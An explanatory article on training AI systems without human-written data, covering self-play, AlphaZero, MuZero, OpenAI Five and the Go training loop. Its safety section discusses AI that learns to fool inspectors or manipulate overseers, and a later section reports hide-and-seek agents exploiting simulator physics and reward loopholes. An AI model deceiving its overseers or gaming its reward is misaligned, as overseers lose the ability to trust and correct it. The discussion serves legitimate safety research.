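# Training capable AI systems on formal, synthetic and simulated domains without human-written data

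## What training without human-written data means

Most AI systems in wide use learn from things people made, such as web pages, books, computer code and records of games. A system trained without human-written data learns instead from games against itself, theorems that a program generates, the output of other programs, or a simulation of the physical world. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s. Its best-known product is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone, as the online tutorial *Self-Play and AlphaZero* recounts.

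"Human-written data" means text, code, proofs, game records and demonstrations that people produced and a developer used for training. It includes the recorded moves of a game between two chess grandmasters, but not the rules of chess or the program that enforces them, although people wrote both. So a system trained without human-written data can still contain a fair amount of human knowledge.

The usual approach uses a great deal of human-written data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include web crawls, software code, licensed datasets, printed texts the company acquired, some users' chats, and text written by other AI models.

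### The moving parts, on a three-by-three board

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show every part of the machinery.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For noughts and crosses, the input could be nine numbers, one per square: 0 for an empty square, 1 for a cross, −1 for a nought. The output could be nine more, giving the probability of playing in each square. The network calculates the output by multiplying and adding the inputs using many other numbers, called weights. A network with random weights plays random moves. Training repeatedly adjusts only the weights, so that the network plays better moves. Training "from scratch" means starting from random weights and using no human-written data at any stage.

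Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The developer takes an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. The same method works on games. If people had written down a million games of noughts and crosses, a network could learn to predict each next move, and it would play about as well as those people did, with the same kinds of mistakes. A network pretrained on the web would also learn the game, from rule pages and forum posts. It would learn a lot about the players too, such as that children like the game, that adults get bored with it, and that a good trap is one the other person fails to notice.

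Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good play. The system acts, receives a number called the reward (say +1 for a win), and changes to get more of it. One of the oldest demonstrations used this game. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a "trial-and-error device" made of matchboxes and coloured beads. Donald Michie, a British researcher, had no computer available, so he used 304 matchboxes, one for each board layout the machine could face. Each bead colour stood for a square. To make a move, the operator found the matching box, shook it, and played the colour that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator put the beads back and added three more of the same colour to each box used. After a draw, the operator added one. After a loss, the operator kept the beads, which made those moves less likely. Michie played against the machine in 1961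 using perfect strategy, and after about twenty games it was drawing consistently.

The modern textbook version replaces the beads with a table. For each position S the table holds V(S), an estimate of the chance of winning from there: 1 for a won position, 0 for a lost or drawn one, and 0.5 for everything else to begin with. Each time the system's chosen move takes the game from S to a later position S′, the program makes the update

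V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

where α is a small fraction such as 0.1. Suppose V(S) is 0.5 and the next move wins. Then V(S) rises to 0.55, and with repetition it creeps towards 1. Positions that lead to S rise after it, so credit for the win travels backwards to the move that set it up. Chess has far too many positions for a table. There a neural network takes the table's place and carries over what it learnt in one position to others like it.

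Michie's machine needed a person to play against. A learner that faces only one opponent learns to beat that opponent, including by exploiting its weaknesses. In self-play, the system plays against itself or a copy of itself, so no human moves enter the training. The games require only computing time, and the opponent gets stronger as the learner improves.

Search means trying out possible moves before choosing one. Noughts and crosses allows at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways of filling the board in order, so a computer can try them all. Chess has too many possible sequences of moves for that, so a network suggests a few to examine. The move chosen after search is usually better than the network's first suggestion, so the developer can train the network to suggest that move next time.

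The last part is the checker, a program that decides whether an answer or a move is correct without a person's judgement. Here it takes a few lines of code to test whether the square is empty and whether there are three in a row. If the answer is a computer program, the checker can be the machine that runs it. For mathematics, it can be a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. With a checker, the whole loop can run unattended. Where there is no checker, as for the quality of an essay, people have to supply the verdicts, which puts human judgement back into the training data.

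Human knowledge also enters through design choices that people wouldn't usually call data. Michie needed only 304 boxes because he had merged layouts that were rotations or mirror images of each other, so the machine never had to learn that these layouts were equivalent.

### Three things that go by "data-free"

Researchers use phrases like "zero data" and "no human data" for procedures that differ a good deal.

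Training without human-written data can mean training from scratch in the strict sense. For example, a randomly initialised network can learn noughts and crosses by playing itself until it stops losing. People provide the rules, the way of turning a board into numbers, and the learning method.

"Training without human-written data" can also mean training on machine-made problems with some human material mixed in. A program might list every legal position in a game, find the best move for each by exhaustive search, and train a network on the results. The designer might then add a few hundred puzzles from a children's book, or seed the generator with positions from real games. In mathematics the human share can be larger, and may include theorem statements that people chose, a library of existing proofs, or a network already trained on human text. These systems may have almost nothing in common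 except that a program wrote most of the examples, and only the training recipe shows how much the human material contributed.

The loosest use is for fine-tuning, in which a network that has already been pretrained is trained further, here on problems it sets itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) advertises "Zero Data" for a method in which a language model invents small programming puzzles and solves them while a code executor checks the answers. Earlier methods labelled "zero" did without worked solutions but still trained on questions and answers that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* does without those too in the final stage of training.

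The "zero data" method of Zhao and colleagues starts from pretrained language models in the Qwen and Llama families, and such models have already learned from trillions of words of human text. Zhao and colleagues liken their approach to AlphaZero. Both use a loop of self-set tasks and automatic rewards, but AlphaZero's network began with random weights, and a language model with random weights would produce gibberish if asked to write a programming puzzle. Their results suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from the same procedure, so the larger pretrained models improved more. In another comparison, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code started 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart at mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that prior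 coding skill increases the gains from the method.

A model pretrained on human-written text has not learnt without human-written data, even if it later trains only on data it generates itself. When judging a claim that a method uses no human-written data, it is most useful to check what the model's weights were before the method began. If they were random, the next thing to check is whether human-written examples were added later.

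### Where such systems stand in late 2026

The strongest general-purpose models all start from human text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical recipe. The model trains on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. The synthetic data also depends on human writing, because a language model that learnt from human text passes on much of what it learnt in the text it generates.

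Systems trained from scratch lead or keep up only in certain domains, generally those with exact rules, experience that is easy to generate and a reliable checker. Board games are the clearest case. No from-scratch system rivals the big language models at writing, law or conversation, and it's hard to see how one could, since training on a domain like chess doesn't teach a network English. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, a method used to train from-scratch systems, is now also a standard way to improve a pretrained model's reasoning.

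If pretraining on human text gives the most capable general systems, developers need a reason to avoid it. In some domains, they avoid it because good human examples are scarce or because they want to surpass human play. Safety is another reason.

### The safety motive

The hope is that a system trained without any human writing would lack the knowledge it needs to deceive or manipulate people. It might be excellent at engineering without knowing that people have beliefs, or that it could benefit from making those beliefs false. This hypothesis applies fully only to training from scratch, since a fine-tuned language model keeps whatever its pretraining taught it about people. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model occasionally produced "concerning" reasoning while training on tasks it set itself.

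*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the case. It defines a human model as any learnt representation of what people want, approve of or do. It is mainly concerned with how to check the work of artificial general intelligence, a future AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Suppose such a system designs a transit network for a city and the plans look excellent. If the system has no model of people, that is decent evidence that the plans are excellent. But if it has learnt what people approve of, it may just have become good at making plans that look excellent to them.

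Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and good designs always pass inspection. If one in ten bad designs passes by luck, about 91% of the designs that pass are good (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). If the system has learned what impresses inspectors and nine in ten of its bad designs pass, the share falls to about 53% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)), even though the inspectors are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the system's outputs and the audit. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep discarding bad-looking designs and repairing the system will slowly select for designs that fool them, though they expect this pressure to be weaker.

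Their other main argument is that a faulty system with a good model of human psychology could hide its activity or manipulate its overseers, while one that knows nothing about people is likely to fail in ways unrelated to them. They suggest that an AI raised in a procedurally generated virtual world, one built by a program following rules, seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

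The main doubt, which Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves, is whether such a system would be useful, since most of what people want from AI is hard to specify without referring to people. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, sketched a more concrete version in 2020 under the name STEM AI. He proposed training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using tools that read the network's internal activity to confirm that it isn't modelling anything outside that sandbox. The proposal restricts subject matter but not authorship, so a STEM AI could still train on proofs and code that people wrote, which would carry traces of their writers. Hubinger's main doubt was that a system that can't think about people can't help to align other AI systems with them, so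 it might give people powerful technology, including the means to build more dangerous AI, with no matching gain in safety. He also thought that, pushed to the limit, the best STEM problem-solvers would probably still acquire goals at odds with human interests, though their ignorance of people would make this easier to prevent.

Another objection is that keeping a system ignorant of humans gives up a safeguard. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, Shah argued that people may need to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it answers, and that a system that learns from this oversight will learn about its overseers. Garrabrant was more pessimistic about the safeguard. He doubted that anyone could ever distinguish a model that is honestly modelling its overseers from one that is manipulating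 them, but thought that distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans might be feasible after a couple of decades' work. He gave "moderate probability" to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability to the claim that such systems would be enough to save the world.

They did agree that the task matters. Shah went further, arguing that a system's task largely determines how much it models people, and matters more than the source of its training feedback. On that view, a physics system might learn little about people even with human feedback, while a system that sells things will have to learn about customers whatever data it starts from. For that reason, Shah favoured steering AI towards work like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

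## Choosing the domain and writing its rules, inputs and rewards

If Shah is right that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, then choosing a domain is partly a safety decision. It's also the main practical constraint, because most domains don't suit this kind of training. A suitable domain needs experience that is easy to generate, a checker that is hard to exploit, and problems that get harder as the system improves.

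### What makes a domain suitable

Learning by trial and error takes many trials. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need about 15,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. It also helped that a chess game lasts only about 80 moves and that a computer can work out each new position almost instantly.

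Checking a step of a formal proof or running a short program is also usually fast. Simulating physics takes more computation, since the simulator has to calculate forces and collisions at every instant, though developers can run many copies at once. Complex video games can be slower still. A match of Dota 2, a team strategy game, lasts about 45 minutes, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training to reach the level of the world champions. Training on physical robots is harder than in any of these domains. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that someone has to keep a half-trained robot safe, reset the scene after each attempt and supply the reward.

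A system that makes millions of attempts will tend to find any gap between what the checker accepts and what the designer wanted. Board games have no such gap, because the rules define winning and a program can apply them exactly. Proof assistants are nearly as good, but they can't confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician intended, so a careless translation can lead to a correct proof of something trivial. Running a program gives its true output, but developers usually judge programs by a set of tests, and one that passes them all can still fail on other inputs. Physics simulators are the weakest of the four, since they only approximate the world and a system can come to depend on their errors.

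The problems also have to match the learner's ability. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and so gets almost no information about which moves were better. In competitive games, self-play provides an opponent at the right level, as long as the game has some depth. Once both players of noughts and crosses are perfect, they always draw and there is nothing left to learn. Proof and programming have no opponent, so something else has to supply problems at the right level, which is why Zhao and colleagues had their model write its own puzzles. A physics simulator doesn't come with tasks, so its designers have to write a series of increasingly hard ones or make agents compete.

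Most human activities fail at least one of these requirements. A computer can produce a million jokes overnight, but only an audience can tell which ones are funny. Medicine has a fairly clear measure of success, but each trial can take months and puts a patient at risk. Teaching and negotiation fail both requirements. Even exact rules aren't always enough. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances, so they need to understand what other people are thinking. A system could easily play Diplomacy against copies of itself, but it would learn what persuades those copies, which may not persuade people.

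### Where human knowledge enters

After choosing a domain, designers have to write its rules, decide what the system observes, and choose the reward. Each of these steps introduces human knowledge.

AlphaZero uses the complete rules of each game during search to work out the position after each simulated move, recognise when the game has ended and score the result.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns a replacement for the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns the recent positions into a list of numbers and calculates a new list for each imagined move. From each list it predicts the best next move, the likely winner and any immediate reward. Training only pushes these predictions to match the moves that search preferred and the results of the games, so the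 numbers need not describe a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when the program searched for ten seconds per move, roughly 100 times as long as in training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", but this is true only of its planning. To train, MuZero still needed a human-written program outside the network that listed the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and reported the result.

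The inputs contain designers' knowledge that is easier to overlook. AlphaZero receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each with 8 by 8 numbers. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand and two record repetitions of the position, which makes 112 grids. The other seven give the player's colour, the move count, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The designers included castling rights because they knew that these matter and that the arrangement of the pieces doesn't always show them.

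MuZero's designers also used their knowledge of the rules of chess to choose its inputs. MuZero receives the last eight positions in Go and shogi, as AlphaZero does, but in chess they gave it the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, which comes to 100 positions.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had two other kinds of built-in knowledge that people sometimes attribute to AlphaZero. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so AlphaGo Zero's designers trained it on all eight equivalent versions of each position. They also tuned its search settings automatically for Go. AlphaZero used neither. Its settings were the same for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which its designers scaled to the typical number of legal moves. It still won 60 games to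 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Rewards contain the most human knowledge in domains where success comes late. In chess, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss are enough. A Dota 2 player makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, and the final result gives little information about which ones mattered. When OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to control a team of five heroes, its designers rewarded or penalized more than 20 kinds of event. Berner and colleagues explain that they wrote the list at the start, based on the team's familiarity with the game. A win earned 5, each unit of gold earned 0.006, a hero's death lost 1, and each second in the wrong part of the map lost 0.15. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already brought a large reward. Players also become far more powerful as a match goes on,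 so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 every ten minutes, which left the others at about 13% of their starting value after 40 minutes.

The designers of OpenAI Five also gave it about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game, instead of the picture a human player sees. Hand-written scripts bought the items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases. The matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

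Berner and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that they used data from human games in one place. To make the system robust, they randomly varied what each hero bought during training, and they drew the extra items from those that people usually buy for that hero. By a strict definition, OpenAI Five used human data, though the effect was probably small because a script controlled the purchases. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

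AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, relied far more heavily on human play. Google DeepMind (2019) first trained the network to imitate anonymised games between people, which alone was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Self-play followed in a league of competing agents, which started only with agents that had learnt by imitation (Google DeepMind, October 2019). The final system ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Self-play improved AlphaStar a great deal, but it built on strategies that people had already worked out.

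DreamerV3 learns to predict what will happen next in its environment and trains on its own predictions, without any recorded human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, so random play will almost never reach one. The designers therefore used human knowledge of how to find diamonds to set intermediate rewards. The agent earned +1 the first time in each game that it obtained each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, such as a log, a wooden pickaxe and an iron pickaxe.

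*TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 only occasionally finds a diamond, even with the milestones. Dreamer 4, the next version, learned the task from 2,500 hours of recorded play by paid contractors and never practised in the game. It was designed for settings like robotics, where practice is too risky or expensive and human recordings are an obvious substitute.

| System | What the designers supplied | Human play in training | From scratch? |
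|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Full rules, used inside the search; board grids with castling rights and draw counters; exploration scaled to each game; a limit on game length | None | Yes |
| MuZero | A program that runs the game, lists the current legal moves and scores the result; a 100-position history for chess | None | Yes |
| OpenAI Five | About 16,000 chosen inputs; hand-weighted rewards; scripts for purchases and the courier; 17 of 117 heroes | Statistics on which items people buy | Almost |
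| AlphaStar | The StarCraft II game and a league of opponents | Recorded games, which the first agents learned to imitate | No |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Rewards for twelve items on the way to a diamond | None | Yes |

### Is any of this a blank slate?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote his paper in response to DeepMind's claims that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge" and "*tabula rasa*", meaning from a blank slate. He treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

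cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in representations, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus argues that DeepMind's Go and chess programs are nowhere near this. Programmers wrote the tree search by hand and supplied the rules and the structure of the board. They also chose convolution, a network design that applies the same small pattern detector at every point on the board. Most of the AlphaGo Zero team knew Go well, and one had been European champion four times.

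Marcus compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system to show that the built-in parts matter. That system received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, with no rules or tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go, saw it fail and didn't report the failure. He has no direct evidence for that, but it is reasonable to infer that if the simpler system can't play Go well, some of AlphaGo's strength comes from what people built into it. He concludes that AI needs more innate structure and proposes ten candidates, including representations of objects, places and causality. He admits that his argument for this is weaker than his argument against DeepMind's description of its results.

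The following year, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that works as a reply, although it is about AI research in general. He argues that over 70 years the most effective methods, by a large margin, have been general ones that make use of growing computing power, namely search and learning. Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps within the span of a project, when the available computing power is roughly fixed. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method with more of it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. Sutton's examples of what designers should not build in include space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which is close to the reverse of Marcus's list.

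Much of the disagreement over AlphaZero is about how to classify tree search. Marcus counts it as built-in human knowledge, while Sutton counts it as the sort of general method that designers should build in. Their more useful disagreement is over what would happen if DeepMind removed more of the human knowledge. Marcus thought DeepMind unlikely to do as well, while Sutton's argument implies that it could do as well or better, given enough computation.

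DeepMind has since tried something close to this experiment, and the results mostly favour Sutton. AlphaZero made no use of Go's symmetries and still beat AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. MuZero then played without using the rules inside its search, with no loss of strength. Marcus had also expected that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either one. MuZero used one algorithm for both and set new records for the average score across 57 Atari games, although its designers gave it different inputs and less search per move for Atari.

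But none of the rounds of removal took out tree search or convolution, so these results don't show that a system could do without them. One experiment suggests that search in particular contributes a lot to performance. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard method that learns without search, the system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

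OpenAI Five provides evidence both for and against hand-written rewards. In a small test, Berner and colleagues removed all of them and trained only on wins and losses. The system reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted player about 105 and the version that beat the world champions 254. It got well past the beginner stage without those rewards, but needed far more experience to do so. That fits Sutton's account of why researchers keep building in knowledge. It also suggests that a team that can afford only one large training run is often right to build it in.

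Marcus is therefore right about the labels, since none of the five systems in the table began as a blank slate. But for the safety motive, the kind of human knowledge matters more than the amount. Castling rights and a 100-position history contain information about chess and very little about people. AlphaStar learned from recorded games, which contain human habits and mistakes, so it learned something about how people behave, even if only in StarCraft.

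### When the reward or the simulator is loose

Designers can also leave gaps in the reward or the simulator, and a system can then score well by doing something nobody intended, as happened in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. An agent that went too far outside the arena received −10, and no agent was rewarded directly for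 using boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them to make shelters. The seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in after another 75 million games. Only 10 million games later, the hiders had started moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move.

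The researchers thought this was the last stage, but training continued. After about 380 million games in total, seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it across the arena to the hiders' shelter. The researchers named this "box surfing". It worked because the designers had let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grab it and move both itself and the box. Bowen Baker, who helped lead the project, told Quanta Magazine (*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*) that the team had not expected box surfing. After 458 million games, the hiders were locking every box before they built their shelter.

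This sequence also depended on the designers' choices. All six stages appeared when the walls, boxes and starting positions were random, but only the first two appeared with one agent per team, no walls and everything else fixed. During training, the part of the network that estimated future reward also received information about the whole arena, including objects the agent couldn't see. Without this information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

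Reward was a poor guide to what the agents were learning. When one team's gain is the other's loss, a steady reward can mean that both sides have stopped learning or that both are improving quickly. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had found the defence against surfing, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box surfing appeared in these statistics only as a slight increase in box movement, so the researchers had to watch the seekers to see what they were doing. They expect this to become impractical as environments grow more complex.

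Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's examples lists several other, cruder exploits. Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders would in rare cases take a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. OpenAI itself notes that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit the environment or its physics.

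Sometimes the simulator worked properly but the reward didn't capture what the researchers wanted. In one variant, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes. This protected the food very well and was a valid solution under the reward.

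How much an exploit matters depends on what the system is for. Box surfing does no harm if the agents will only ever play in that simulator, but a robot that had learned it would get stuck on a real box. The designers can fix each gap once they know about it, as they did with the penalty for leaving the arena. Finding the gaps is harder, and the six stages of hide-and-seek suggest that new ones can appear long after training seems to have settled.

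### Questions for judging a claim of "no human data"

- Did the network start from random weights, with no human examples added later, even as summary statistics like OpenAI Five's shopping habits?
- What does the reward pay for besides final success, and how did the designers choose the amounts?
- Which inputs would make sense only to someone who already knew the domain, as with MuZero's 100 chess positions?
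- Which decisions do scripts handle, and which parts of the domain did the designers leave out?
- Have the developers removed any of this help and measured how much performance fell?
- Has anyone watched what the system does, or do they have only its scores?

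## Self-play in games where nothing is hidden

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and one side's gain is the other's loss. These games also lack the loose rewards and faulty physics that the hide-and-seek agents exploited. Self-play has had its best results in such games, but also one of its most instructive failures.

Most of the evidence comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. It is very hard to judge who is ahead halfway through a game. According to *Learning to Play*, no one managed to write successful rules of thumb for this, so programs had to learn from game records or from self-play.

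### The training loop

DeepMind introduced its self-play loop with AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the system in full. AlphaZero applied a more general version of the loop to chess and shogi as well as Go.

The network has weights θ, takes a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The second output, v, is a number that estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

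The program plays games against itself and runs a tree search before every move. It stores each position with the search's move probabilities, π, and the game's final result, z, from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its predicted move probabilities, p, get closer to π and its predicted result, v, gets closer to z. The updated network guides the search in the next batch of games.

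The loop depends on search playing better than the network alone. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

### Choosing one move by hand

A search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move a with the highest value of

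Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the probability the network gave the move. N counts how often the search has tried it, and the sum under the square root counts the tries for all moves from that position. Q is the network's average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the network rated highly but the search has tried little. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds it to the tree and includes the evaluation in Q for every move on the path.

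Suppose c is 1, there are three legal moves, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The 17th simulation goes to B. If it reaches a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.9, B's average falls to 0.10 and its total to 0.28, so the next simulation goes to A. If simulations of B keep returning 0.30 instead, B gets all nine from the 17th to the 25th. The counts are then 10, 14 and 1, so B is the most-visited move. Dividing by 25 gives π = (0.40, 0.56, 0.04), compared with the network's original (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The search has changed the program's choice, and training will push the network towards B in positions like this one.

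AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800. To vary its games, AlphaGo Zero picked each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each option, and after that it played the most-visited move. It also replaced a quarter of each move probability at the top of the search tree with random noise, because the search might otherwise never try a move that the network wrongly rated near zero.

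Training then reduces this quantity, the loss, over positions sampled from recent games:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

If the network's estimate v in the example is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, then z is 1 and the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is 0.97, and would fall to 0.82 if p matched π exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

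As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested its new network after every 1,000 training steps. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero omits this test and always generates games with its latest weights.

### What the original runs achieved

| Run | Games against itself | Training time | Match result |
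|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91.2% against Elmo |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in 2017. Both had learned from human games. The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo combined very fast search with evaluation rules that people had designed and tuned.

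AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Generating AlphaGo Zero's self-play games took far more computing power. At 0.4 seconds per move and perhaps 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games add up to about 12 years of play, so finishing in three days means running about 1,500 games at once.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report AlphaZero's chess results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of their work. In the first version, each side had a fixed minute per move and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. In the final version, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero examined about 60,000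 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still came out ahead when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The researchers also repeated the training from new random weights and got similar strength each time.

The large runs rediscovered much of what people know about Go, in a slightly different order. After three hours AlphaGo Zero was chasing captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it was fighting over territory and the safety of groups. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown ones. It was late to understand ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board and among the first things a human student learns.

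### Learning from people against learning from self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They then compared the two networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

The human-trained network chose the professional's move 54.3% of the time. The self-play network reached 49.0% after three days, and the larger one 51.3% after 40 days. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. Self-play also gave better predictions of who would win the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 (one sentence in the paper's main text reverses these two figures).

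So the better imitator was the weaker player, which means that accuracy at predicting human moves is a poor measure of strength.

The comparison doesn't settle whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games, is a closer test. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but it also had hand-made input features and an older method of evaluating positions, so the human games may not be why it lost.

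### Why practice against a copy can be enough

AlphaZero never met Stockfish or a human player during training. There is a mathematical reason why it could still do well against them.

Write u(x, y) for the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. Suppose self-play arrives at a pair of strategies, x* and y*, from which neither side gains by changing strategy alone. That is a Nash equilibrium. The second player's gain is the first player's loss, so if no change of y helps the second player, no change of y hurts the first:

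u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every y

The strategy x* therefore secures at least this result against every possible opponent, including ones that never appeared in training. The result is called the minimax value, the most that the first player can guarantee:

u(x*, y*) = max_x min_y u(x, y)

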